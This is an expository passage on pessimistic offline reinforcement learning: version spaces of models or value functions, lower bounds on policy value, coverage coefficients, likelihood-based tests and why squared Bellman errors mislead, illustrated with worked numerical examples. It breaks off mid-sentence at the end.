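# Pessimistic lower bounds on policy performance from the models consistent with offline data

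## Learning a policy from logged data and the problem of missing coverage

Offline reinforcement learning means choosing a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, typically hospital records or driving logs, without being able to try anything new. The main difficulty is that some rules look good only because the record contains so little evidence about them. To address this, one family of pessimistic methods keeps every hypothesis about the candidate rules' performance that fits the record (a set called the version space), scores each rule by its lowest value under any of these hypotheses, and picks the rule with the highest score. If the true hypothesis is in the set, each rule's actual average performance is at least as high as its score.

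### States, actions and values

Theorists usually describe the decision problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent observes a state $s$, such as a patient's condition, and takes an action $a$, such as giving a dose of a drug. The agent receives a reward $r$, a number measuring how good the immediate result was, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

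Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from the start shrinks by a factor $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows it from the start:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, this sum is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call that number the effective horizon in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, because it also measures how far ahead rewards still matter. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 steps.

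Two further quantities come up constantly. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward of starting in state $s$, taking action $a$ once, and following $\pi$ from then on. Averaging it over the starting states and over the first action that $\pi$ would take gives back $J(\pi)$. The occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

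$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward, then the policy's value is $J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. The value therefore depends on the share $d^\pi(s,a)$ of each state-action pair and on the expected reward for that pair. The learner has only the log and doesn't know either quantity.

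The log is a list of tuples $(s, a, r, s')$, each recording one step. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the log, for example the habits of a hospital's doctors. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) treat the tuples as independent draws, with the pair $(s,a)$ coming from some data distribution $d^D$ and the environment generating $r$ and $s'$. They call this a simplification, since consecutive steps of one patient's treatment depend on each other.

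### Why the best-looking policy disappoints

Ordinary reinforcement learning tests a policy by running it. Jamieson's *Lecture 3*, from a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, gives reasons why this may not be an option: a dosing agent that experiments in intensive care could harm patients, losses in a financial market cannot be undone, and sometimes the environment that produced the data no longer exists. A simulator would help, but Jiang and Xie point out that accurate simulators are hard to build when patients or students are part of the environment. The learner therefore has data only on what the behaviour policy tried. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with exploration, where the agent can collect the data it lacks.

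If we estimate every candidate policy's value from the log and pick the highest, we tend to pick a policy whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that an option chosen this way is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and we estimate each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages about 0.85, although the option we choose is worth zero.

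In that example the choice does no harm because the options are equally good. It does harm when the errors differ in size, because a bad option with a very noisy estimate can then have the highest estimate. More data may not help. Chen and colleagues consider two options, worth 1 and 0, and a log of $N$ trials in which the good option appears $N-1$ times and the bad one once. Each reward has normal noise with standard deviation 1. Picking the option with the higher average loses at least 0.075 in expectation for every $N \geq 2$, because all the extra trials go to the option whose value the learner already knows well.

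When a problem has many steps, the same mistake can affect choices in other states. Jamieson describes a state that appears only a few times in the log, where noise in the estimated transitions falsely suggests a high reward. A policy that maximises estimated value may then choose actions that lead to that state.

### A bandit with three arms

The solution is easiest to see in a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with only one state, in which each action (an "arm") gives a random reward and has no further consequences. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and the log looks like this. The numbers are invented, and the learner does not have access to the last column.

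| Arm | Times tried | Average reward | 95% interval | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.68 |
| B | 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.62 |
| C | 2 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 | 0.40 |

Arm C has the best average because it produced a reward on both tries. An arm with a true mean of 0.40 does this 16% of the time, so the result is not unusual.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean. For all three intervals to hold at once with that probability, the learner replaces $2/\delta$ by $6/\delta$, which splits the allowed chance of error among the arms. With $\delta = 0.05$, each interval extends about $1.55/\sqrt{n}$ to either side of the average, which is 0.08 for arm A, 0.15 for arm B and 1.09 for arm C. The figure for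 arm C is larger than the whole range of possible rewards, so the learner has learned essentially nothing about that arm from its two tries.

Choosing the arm with the highest lower bound picks A, the best arm, whereas choosing by the highest average picks C, which earns 0.28 less per pull.

This was not luck, and the reason takes one line. Write $R(a)$ for the true mean of arm $a$ and $R^-(a)$ for the lower end of its interval. Let $a^\star$ be the best arm and $\hat a$ the arm with the highest lower end. If the intervals hold, then

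$$R(a^\star) - R(\hat a) \;\leq\; R(a^\star) - R^-(\hat a) \;\leq\; R(a^\star) - R^-(a^\star).$$

The first step holds because $R^-(\hat a)$ is no higher than the true mean of the chosen arm. The second holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower end, so $R^-(\hat a)$ is at least $R^-(a^\star)$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underrates the best arm, here $0.68 - 0.62 = 0.06$. This bound does not depend on how badly the log covers arm C, whereas a guarantee for the highest-average rule has to allow for the worst estimation error among all the arms.

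The derivation does not require $a^\star$ to be the best arm, as Jiang and Xie stress. Suppose arm C had a mean of 0.9. The lower-end rule would still pick A and lose 0.22, and the inequality with C as $a^\star$ would bound the loss only by 0.9, which is useless. With A as $a^\star$, however, the inequality still guarantees that the learner's choice is at most 0.06 worse than A. Theorists call the policy used as $a^\star$ the comparator.

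The second scenario matters because the naive rule would have been right in it. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares three rules for bandits with fixed counts, which choose the arm with the highest lower end, the highest average, or the highest upper end. In the worst case all three are equally good up to logarithmic factors, because the least-tried arm dominates the worst case under any rule. On particular problems they differ a great deal. The lower-end rule does well whenever the log contains many tries of at least one good arm. The upper-end rule beats the lower-end rule when the log contains many tries of the bad arms and hardly any of the good ones. Simulations with 100 arms produced clear cases of each kind.

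Xiao and colleagues do find a reason to favour pessimism. If the $m$ of $k$ arms that the log covers well are chosen at random, the loss bound for the lower-end rule is smaller than the one for the upper-end rule with probability at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$. That minimum probability is 2/3 for one arm out of three, and it approaches 1 as the number of arms grows. The result is limited evidence because it compares only bounds and assumes that coverage is random. Pessimism relies on whoever produced the log having chosen good actions at least some of the time.

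### Coverage

In a bandit, the learner can see how well the log covers an arm by counting. With many states the corresponding question is whether the log contains the states and actions that a policy would visit. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient,

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

If $C_\pi = 5$, no state-action pair is more than five times as frequent under the policy as in the data. The smallest possible value is 1, which occurs when the two distributions are identical. If the policy visits a state-action pair that the behaviour policy never produces, $C_\pi$ is infinite. For a policy that always pulls one arm of a bandit, the coefficient is one divided by that arm's share of the data. In the example's log, this is about 1.3 for arm A, 5 for B and 251 for C.

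The coefficient translates directly into an amount of data. For a bandit with $K$ arms and $N$ logged tries, write $C^\star$ for the coefficient of the best arm. Chen and colleagues prove that the lower-end rule, with suitable intervals, loses at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \log(4K/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $N$ is at least $8C^\star\log(2/\delta)$. Halving the loss takes about four times the data, and a log that covers the best arm half as well needs to be twice as long. The learner does not have to know $C^\star$ to get this guarantee.

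Older theory relied on a much stronger assumption, that $C_\pi$ is modest for every candidate policy, so that the learner could evaluate all of them accurately. Jiang and Xie illustrate how demanding this can be with a tree-shaped environment, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $H$ steps, there are $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ paths, each defining a policy. However the data is distributed, the largest coefficient is at least $|\mathcal{A}|^H$, which is more than a million for two actions and twenty steps.

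Single-policy coverage requires only that the log cover one good policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, order logs by the coefficient of the optimal policy. If it equals 1, an expert produced the data and a learner could simply copy the expert. At larger values, the log mixes good decisions with others that an optimal policy would never make. A log from competent doctors can cover their usual treatments very well but contain nothing about a drug they never prescribe. A pessimistic learner has a guarantee relative to the doctors' policy, but it avoids the drug even if the drug is better.

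Single-policy coverage has become the common assumption. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes how the field gradually moved towards it, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still relies on a version of it. It is weaker than full coverage, but it may still not hold. Steier notes that when the target policy's coverage coefficient is infinite, no method can consistently improve on the status quo without further assumptions. Finer measures of coverage, which exploit similarities between states, can stay finite in some of these cases.

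In a bandit, the learner can compute an arm's coverage from the counts. In a multi-step problem, $d^\pi$ depends on the environment's unknown transition probabilities, so the learner cannot compute $C_\pi$ and subtract a matching penalty from each policy's estimated value. It needs a lower bound that reflects poor coverage without requiring $C_\pi$ as an input.

### Reweighting whole trajectories

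One well-known estimator seems to avoid much of this. Importance sampling takes each complete trajectory in the log, meaning the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards, and multiplies its total reward by how much more likely the new policy was to choose those actions than the behaviour policy:

$$\rho_0\,\rho_1\cdots\rho_{H-1}\,\bigl(r_0+\gamma r_1+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}r_{H-1}\bigr),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability that $\pi$ gives to the action logged at step $t$, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy gave it. The average over the log is an unbiased estimate of $J(\pi)$, provided that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that $\pi$ might take. It requires no model of the environment and no hypotheses about values.

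The problem comes from multiplying the ratios. If each ratio can be as large as $C_{\mathcal{A}}$, the product can reach $C_{\mathcal{A}}^H$, and Jiang and Xie's bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{C_{\mathcal{A}}^H/n}$ for $n$ trajectories. This problem is called the curse of horizon, after *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018).

Jiang and Xie illustrate it with an environment that has one state and two actions. The behaviour policy tosses a fair coin at every step, and the new policy always takes the first action. With twenty steps, a trajectory gets a weight of $2^{20}$, about a million, if the coin picked the first action every time, and a weight of zero otherwise. A log of 10,000 trajectories has roughly a 99% chance of containing no such run, and then the estimate is exactly zero whatever the rewards were. Yet the coefficient $C_\pi$ is only 2 here, and the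 same log contains about 100,000 tries of the first action, enough to estimate its average reward to within 0.005.

One can also weight each step by how much more often the new policy would be in that state taking that action than the logging policy, instead of multiplying ratios along the trajectory. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) proved that under mild assumptions the variance of the whole-trajectory estimator always grows exponentially with the horizon, and that weighting by state and action can reduce this to growth with the square of the horizon. They also built a two-step example in which the state-based weights raise the variance from 0.23 to 0.32. Their analysis takes the correct weights as given, but a learner with only a log would have to estimate them without knowing the environment's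 transition probabilities.

The coin-toss problem is easy because all million action sequences pass through the same state, so evidence from one trajectory bears on all the others. Hypotheses about $Q^\pi$ make use of this because they assign values to states and actions instead of whole histories. But this approach requires the learner to start with a class of hypotheses rich enough to include the truth, or something close to it.

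## The version space of performance functions

To choose between policies, the learner needs only one number per policy from each hypothesis. A performance function assigns such a number to every candidate policy, and the true performance function is $J$. A hypothesis about how a drug affects blood pressure determines a performance function indirectly, because someone who knew the drug's effects could calculate how well each dosing policy would do.

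### From concept learning to policies

The term "version space" comes from Tom Mitchell's work on concept learning, in which a program learns a general rule from positive and negative examples. A program that commits to one rule may have to revise it when a later example conflicts with it. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) avoided this by keeping every rule that fits the examples so far and deleting those that conflict with each new example. He applied the method in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

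Suppose the rule is a whole-number cut-off, and every number up to the cut-off counts as positive. A positive example at 4 and a negative one at 7 leave three possible cut-offs: 4, 5 and 6. All three classify 3 as positive and 8 as negative, but they disagree on 5 and 6. The learner can therefore tell which classifications the examples determine.

Exact elimination fails when the data contain errors. If a third example records 3 as negative, no cut-off fits all the examples, so the version space is empty. Hirsh's *Learning from Data with Bounded Inconsistency* generalises Mitchell's approach to keep rules that miss some of the data by only a small amount. If each recorded number can be off by one, a cut-off of 3 stays in the version space because it misses two of the examples by one unit each.

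Offline reinforcement learning needs a similar tolerance because rewards and transitions are random. The true hypothesis rarely fits a finite log perfectly, and a false one often fits it slightly better. The learner therefore keeps every hypothesis whose fit is within some threshold.

Li, Boots and Cheng (2023), in *MAHALO*, give a general definition, which they use for logs that lack some rewards or actions. If $\Pi$ is the set of candidate policies, the version space $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of functions $\hat J : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$ that remain feasible after the learner has seen the data. Their example is a two-legged robot whose log shows that falling down earns nothing. Every surviving hypothesis then gives zero reward for falling, but the hypotheses may differ on the reward for other behaviour. The pessimistic lower bound for a policy is the smallest value in the set:

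$$J^-(\pi) = \min_{\hat J \in \mathcal{J}} \hat J(\pi).$$

If $J$ itself is in $\mathcal{J}$, this minimum cannot exceed $J(\pi)$, because $J(\pi)$ is one of the numbers over which the learner minimises.

### Models, reward functions and value functions

In practice, researchers specify performance functions indirectly by choosing a class of simpler objects, each of which determines a value for any policy. Listing the functions themselves is impractical because even a small problem has an enormous number of policies.

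The most direct choice is a model $M$ of the environment, made up of transition probabilities $P_M$ and a reward function $R_M$. Running a policy inside the model gives an occupancy $d^\pi_M$, and with it a value:

$$J_M(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi_M(s,a)\,R_M(s,a).$$

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) assumes that the learner knows the rewards, so its hypotheses differ only in the transition probabilities, which determine how often a policy reaches each state. If the learner instead knows the transitions but not the rewards, the policy's occupancy $d^\pi$ is the same under every hypothesis, and each candidate reward function $g$ gives the performance $J_g(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,g(s,a)$.

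*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses models that combine transitions and rewards. It illustrates the resulting set with a row of five cells, where the agent starts in the middle. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1.0, but the log comes from a policy that always goes left. Models that fit this log well assign nearly the same value to going left. Because the log contains no data about the cells on the right, some of these models give the agent a reward of 1.0 for going right, and others give it nothing.

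A third option is to skip the model and use a class of candidate action-value functions $f(s,a)$, each of them a guess at $Q^\pi$. As Jiang and Xie write it, such a guess gives the policy the value

$$J_f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, f(s,a)\Bigr],$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. If $f$ equals $Q^\pi$, the result is $J(\pi)$.

Unlike a model, a single function $f$ cannot serve for all policies, even though the formula accepts any policy. If we insert $Q^\pi$ into the formula for another policy $\pi'$, we get the value of following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ after that.

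An action-value function that is correct for one policy can give too low or too high a value for another, as a problem with one state shows. Going left gives a reward of 0, going right gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.5$. The policy that always goes left has value 0, and the policy that always goes right has value $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \cdots = 2$. The correct action-value function for the always-left policy is 0 for left and 1 for right, so using it to evaluate the always-right policy gives 1 instead of 2. The correct function for the always-right policy is $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$ for left and 2 for right, so using it to evaluate the always-left policy gives 1 instead of 0.

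*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore forms a separate version space $\mathcal{F}_{\pi,\varepsilon}$ for each policy. It contains the functions that nearly satisfy the equation for $Q^\pi$ on the logged data, where $\varepsilon$ is the threshold. A function $f$ may belong to one policy's set but not to another's.

These separate sets still fit the general definition. Choosing a surviving $f_\pi$ for every policy gives one performance function, $\hat J(\pi) = J_{f_\pi}(\pi)$. The choices are independent, so the function may combine an optimistic estimate for one policy with a pessimistic estimate for another, even if no single environment could produce both. This does not affect $J^-(\pi)$, which concerns one policy at a time, but it matters when the learner wants to know how much better one policy is than another.

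Keeping a separate set for each policy also requires more data, because every set must contain the right function at the same time. The guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove therefore includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. Uehara and Sun use a single set of models, and if it contains the true model, the lower bounds for all policies hold simultaneously. Their guarantee has no such term, and it also covers policies that base their actions on the whole history instead of just the current state. However, the learner's class must contain a correct description of the environment's transitions, which Uehara and Sun acknowledge is usually considered a stronger requirement than containing the right value functions.

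### Four models and three policies

The following example uses a single set of models. The log contains a lot of evidence about policy A, some about B and hardly any about C. The learner does not know which model is true. All the numbers are invented.

| Model | Fit to the log | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Best | 5.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| M2 | Within the threshold | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
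| M3 (the truth) | Within the threshold | 5.2 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| M4 | Ruled out | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

M4 fails because it gives A a value of 9.0, but A earned about 5 in the log. The other three models give A nearly the same value, and all remain in the version space. The log does not contain enough evidence to choose between their very different values for C.

A learner that trusts the best-fitting model picks C, expecting 9.0, and earns 0. The pessimistic learner first takes the smallest surviving value for each policy:

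$$
\begin{aligned}
J^-(A) &= \min(5.0,\ 4.8,\ 5.2) = 4.8,\\
J^-(B) &= \min(6.0,\ 4.5,\ 7.0) = 4.5,\\
J^-(C) &= \min(9.0,\ 2.0,\ 0.0) = 0.0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The learner picks A, which has the highest minimum, and earns 5.2. B would have earned 7.0, so the learner loses 1.8 by being cautious. But it could not exclude M2, under which B earns only 4.5.

The learner can also measure the uncertainty in each policy's value by subtracting the smallest surviving value from the largest. The difference is 0.4 for A, 2.5 for B and 9.0 for C. Xie and colleagues show that if the true value functions survive, the chosen policy is worse than any other candidate by at most that candidate's difference. The same argument works for models, and here it guarantees that the choice is at most 2.5 worse than B. The learner doesn't need to compute a concentrability coefficient for this bound, because poor coverage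 is already reflected in the range of values that the surviving models give to a policy.

M2 gives the lowest values for policies A and B, and M3 gives the lowest value for C. Because the worst model depends on the policy, the learner has to repeat the minimisation for each policy it considers.

Keeping M4 would leave the bounds for A and C at 4.8 and 0.0 but lower the bound for B from 4.5 to 3.0. In general, adding a hypothesis to the set can never raise a minimum, so a set that is too large gives valid but looser lower bounds.

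Removing hypotheses can instead make a lower bound too high. Without M3, the bound for C would rise to 2.0, above C's true value of 0. The learner would still choose A, but only because M2 also gives C a low value. If M2 were also missing, only M1 would remain, and the pessimistic rule would choose C, as the best-fit rule does.

### Minimising over whole functions

Each hypothesis assigns values to all policies jointly, so considering each policy's values separately can discard information. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) adapt Mitchell's version space to reward functions that mark a language model's answers as good (1) or bad (0). They interpret pessimism as scoring each answer by the smallest reward that any surviving function gives it, and they construct a case where this fails. For a question that is not in the training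 data, some surviving reward functions accept only the first of two answers, and others accept only the second. The smallest reward is 0 for both answers, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either, although every surviving function accepts at least one.

A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two answers has a value of 0 if we use the separate minima as rewards. Under any of the surviving reward functions, it is worth at least ½, so the minimum over whole functions is ½. A lower bound on a policy's value can therefore be much higher than the value calculated from lower bounds on its parts. Pessimism would still fail the criterion of Hanneke and colleagues, which requires a good answer with probability close to 1.

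### Confidence intervals

A version space gives every policy a confidence interval, which runs from the smallest to the largest value that the functions in the space assign to that policy. In the example, the intervals are 4.8 to 5.2 for A, 4.5 to 7.0 for B and 0.0 to 9.0 for C.

The intervals contain less information than the models. From the intervals alone, B could be 0.7 worse than A, with B at 4.5 and A at 5.2, but no surviving model has that combination. B is 1.0 better than A under M1, 0.3 worse under M2 and 1.8 better under M3, so the learner can conclude that B is at most 0.3 worse. Value functions chosen separately for each policy cannot support this conclusion, because the guess for A does not constrain the guess for B.

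If a learner builds a separate 95% interval for each of many policies, some of the intervals will probably miss the true values unless it widens them all, as with the three arms of the bandit. If it uses one set of models instead, every policy's lower bound is valid as long as the true model is in the set, however many policies there are.

### Bayesian posteriors

A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability before seeing the data, then updates it on the data to get a posterior. A version space includes or excludes each hypothesis without weighting them, so one that fits the data just well enough to be included counts as much in the minimum as the one that fits best.

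The usual Bayesian objective is the policy's average value under the posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) relates this average to the pessimistic minimum through the posterior's support, the set of models to which it gives positive probability. If the support is the version space, a policy's average value is never lower than its minimum over that space, because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

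The choice of policy then depends on the weights. Suppose the posterior gives M1, M2 and M3 equal probability. The averages are 5.0 for A, 5.8 for B and 3.7 for C, so the Bayesian learner picks B and earns 7.0, more than the pessimist. If the probabilities are instead 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the averages become 4.96, 5.65 and 6.0, so the learner picks C and earns nothing. The pessimist picks A in both cases because the minima do not depend on the weights.

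One intermediate objective, conditional value at risk, averages only over the worst outcomes up to a chosen share of the probability. With the second set of weights and a share of 10%, it gives 4.8, 4.5 and 0.0, the same as the minima. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes such risk-sensitive objectives as typical of Bayesian reinforcement learning and argues against them because pessimism may make policies generalise worse. It bases this concern on other studies, which found that offline methods generalise better when the data cover more states and actions. That correlation is indirect evidence, since it concerns the breadth of the data and does not isolate the effect of the pessimistic objective.

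Uehara and Sun propose a Bayesian method alongside their pessimistic one. It repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and improves the policy a little inside that model, without constructing a lower bound. They acknowledge that its guarantee holds only on average over models drawn from the prior, whereas the guarantee for their version-space method holds for whichever model in the class is true. The Bayesian method can do much worse than that average in an environment to which the prior gave little weight.

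### Ensembles of trained networks

In practice, researchers often replace the posterior with an ensemble, a small collection of models, usually neural networks trained on the same log from different random starting points. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives each of the $N$ networks a weight of $1/N$ and measures uncertainty at a state and action by how much their average predictions differ.

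The lowest value in an ensemble can be higher than the minimum over the version space, because the networks are only a sample of the models that fit the log. They are trained to fit the log, and nothing in training pushes them towards the extremes of the version space. Suppose each training run independently produces something like M1, M2 or M3 with probability 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There is then a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of five networks resembles M3, in which case the lowest value for C is at least 2.0 and the supposed lower bound is wrong. There is an 8% chance ($0.6^5$) that all five resemble M1. They then all give C a value of about 9.0, and because they agree so closely, C looks safe even though it is the worst policy.

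Training more networks would help, but even many runs may miss some models consistent with the data, because the runs are not independent. Networks with the same architecture and training method can make the same errors in regions that the log does not cover.

The alternative is to search for a model that makes the policy's value as low as possible while still fitting the log. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this with the policy's value measured relative to a reference policy, and they need only one model where other methods train an ensemble. For large neural networks, the search is approximate and can stop before it finds the lowest value. The result is then higher than the true minimum over the version space and may also exceed the policy's actual value.

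## How hypotheses are tested against the log

A transition model predicts next states, so the learner can compare its predictions directly with the next states in the log. An action-value function predicts a sum of future rewards, which no single logged step contains, so the learner can only check whether its values at successive steps agree with each other and with the logged rewards. Either check measures how badly the hypothesis fits, and the learner compares this error with the threshold.

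### The likelihood of a transition model

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gives to the next states in the log. This is a product of many probabilities, so it is easier to work with its logarithm, which is a sum. Uehara and Sun keep a model $M$ from a class $\mathcal{M}$ if its average log-likelihood is close to the best in the class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P_M(s' \mid s,a) \;\geq\; \max_{M' \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P_{M'}(s' \mid s,a) \;-\; c_1\frac{\log(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

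Here $n$ is the number of logged steps, $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. Models are compared with the best-fitting model rather than a fixed threshold because even the true model gives the log a tiny probability if outcomes are very random.

Suppose the only unknown is the probability that a patient recovers after a treatment, and the class contains five models, with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. In each of three invented logs, 60% of the patients recover. The table shows how far each model's total log-likelihood falls below the best.

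| Recovery probability in the model | 10 patients | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 192.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 81.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 20.1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 22.6 |

With five models and $\delta = 0.05$, a threshold of $\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ on the total shortfall equals $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. This threshold keeps all five models after 10 patients, three after 100 and one after 1,000, because it stays fixed while the shortfalls of the wrong models grow with the amount of data.

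Bhardwaj and colleagues give a short proof that this threshold is high enough. Take any model $M$ and divide its likelihood by that of the true model $M^\star$. Over all the logs that the true environment could produce, this ratio averages 1, because for a single step

$$\sum_{s'} P_{M^\star}(s' \mid s,a)\,\frac{P_M(s' \mid s,a)}{P_{M^\star}(s' \mid s,a)} = \sum_{s'} P_M(s' \mid s,a) = 1.$$

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean 1 exceeds $|\mathcal{M}|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{M}|$. Summing this bound over all the models shows that the probability that any model's log-likelihood exceeds the true model's by more than $\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ is at most $\delta$.

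A lower threshold would give a smaller version space, but it can exclude the true model. If the true recovery probability is 0.5 and the log covers 100 patients, a threshold of 1 excludes the true model about 13% of the time. The threshold of 4.6 excludes it about 0.2% of the time, well within the 5% that the proof allows. A threshold of 20 would be too high, because the model with probability 0.3 would stay in the version space after the 100-patient log, and a pessimistic learner would have to plan for half the recovery rate it observed.

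When the rewards are also unknown, Bhardwaj and colleagues add a squared error to the loss:

$$\mathcal{E}_D(M) = \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left[\left(\frac{r - R_M(s,a)}{V_{\max}}\right)^2 + \log \frac{1}{P_M(s' \mid s,a)}\right],$$

where $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the value functions. They keep the models whose loss is within $c\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ of the smallest, for some constant $c$. Their threshold does not shrink with $n$ because they add up the losses where Uehara and Sun average them. Noise in the rewards does no harm here, since on average it adds the same amount to every model's squared error and cancels when the learner compares two models.

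Both tests constrain a model only on the states and actions in the log, so for a treatment that never appears there, a surviving model can predict anything the class permits. Bhardwaj and colleagues measure the remaining error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. Averaged over the data distribution, the squared total variation between a surviving model and the truth is at most of order $\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/n$.

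The likelihood test can reject a model that is approximately right. If a model gives probability zero to a transition that occurs once in a million steps, a single occurrence in the log makes its log-likelihood minus infinity, however accurate the model is elsewhere. When no model in the class is exactly true, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest smoothing the likelihood, or assuming that some model's log-probabilities are close to the true ones for every transition. Uehara and Sun also analyse a test that finds the best-fitting model and keeps the models within a small average squared total variation of it. Missing one rare transition hardly affects that distance, but the likelihood test is generally easier to compute.

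### Why squared Bellman errors mislead

Action-value functions have no likelihood, but the true one satisfies a consistency condition. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ turns a function $f$ into a new function by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma f(s',\pi)\bigr], \qquad f(s',\pi) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,f(s',a').$$

The expectation is over the reward and the next state after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The true function $Q^\pi$ is the only one that the operator leaves unchanged, so it satisfies the Bellman equation $Q^\pi = \mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi$. For any other function $f$, the difference $f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the Bellman error. A natural test would keep the functions whose squared Bellman error is small on average over the data.

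The learner cannot compute $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ because it does not know the transition probabilities. It has one observed outcome for each logged step, so it might use the target $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ instead and calculate the average of

$$\bigl(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\bigr)^2.$$

This average mixes the Bellman error with noise. Suppose a patient receives a treatment that gives no immediate reward. At the next step the patient is equally likely to be well, with a reward of 10, or ill, with a reward of 0, and the record ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the true value is 10 when the patient is well, 0 when ill and $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ at the time of treatment. A false function $f$ gives 10, 4 and 6.3 in the same three states.

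| Step | Share of the log | $Q^\pi$ | $f$ | Squared difference from target, $Q^\pi$ | Squared difference from target, $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 1/2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 20.25 | 7.29 |
| Well | 1/4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ill | 1/4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Average over the log | | | | 10.125 | 7.645 |

The false function $f$ appears to fit better than $Q^\pi$. Under $Q^\pi$, the target after treatment is either 9 or 0, so the prediction of 4.5 is always off by 4.5, though it is right on average. Under $f$, the targets are 9 and 3.6, so the prediction of 6.3 is off by only 2.7. The error is smaller because $f$ overvalues illness, which brings the two targets closer together. More data would not correct this, and a learner that kept only $f$ would take 6.3 as its lower bound for a policy worth 4.5.

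In ordinary regression, including the regression on rewards above, the noise is the same for every candidate. Here the target contains the candidate function, so the noise differs from one function to another. Jiang and Xie write the relationship as

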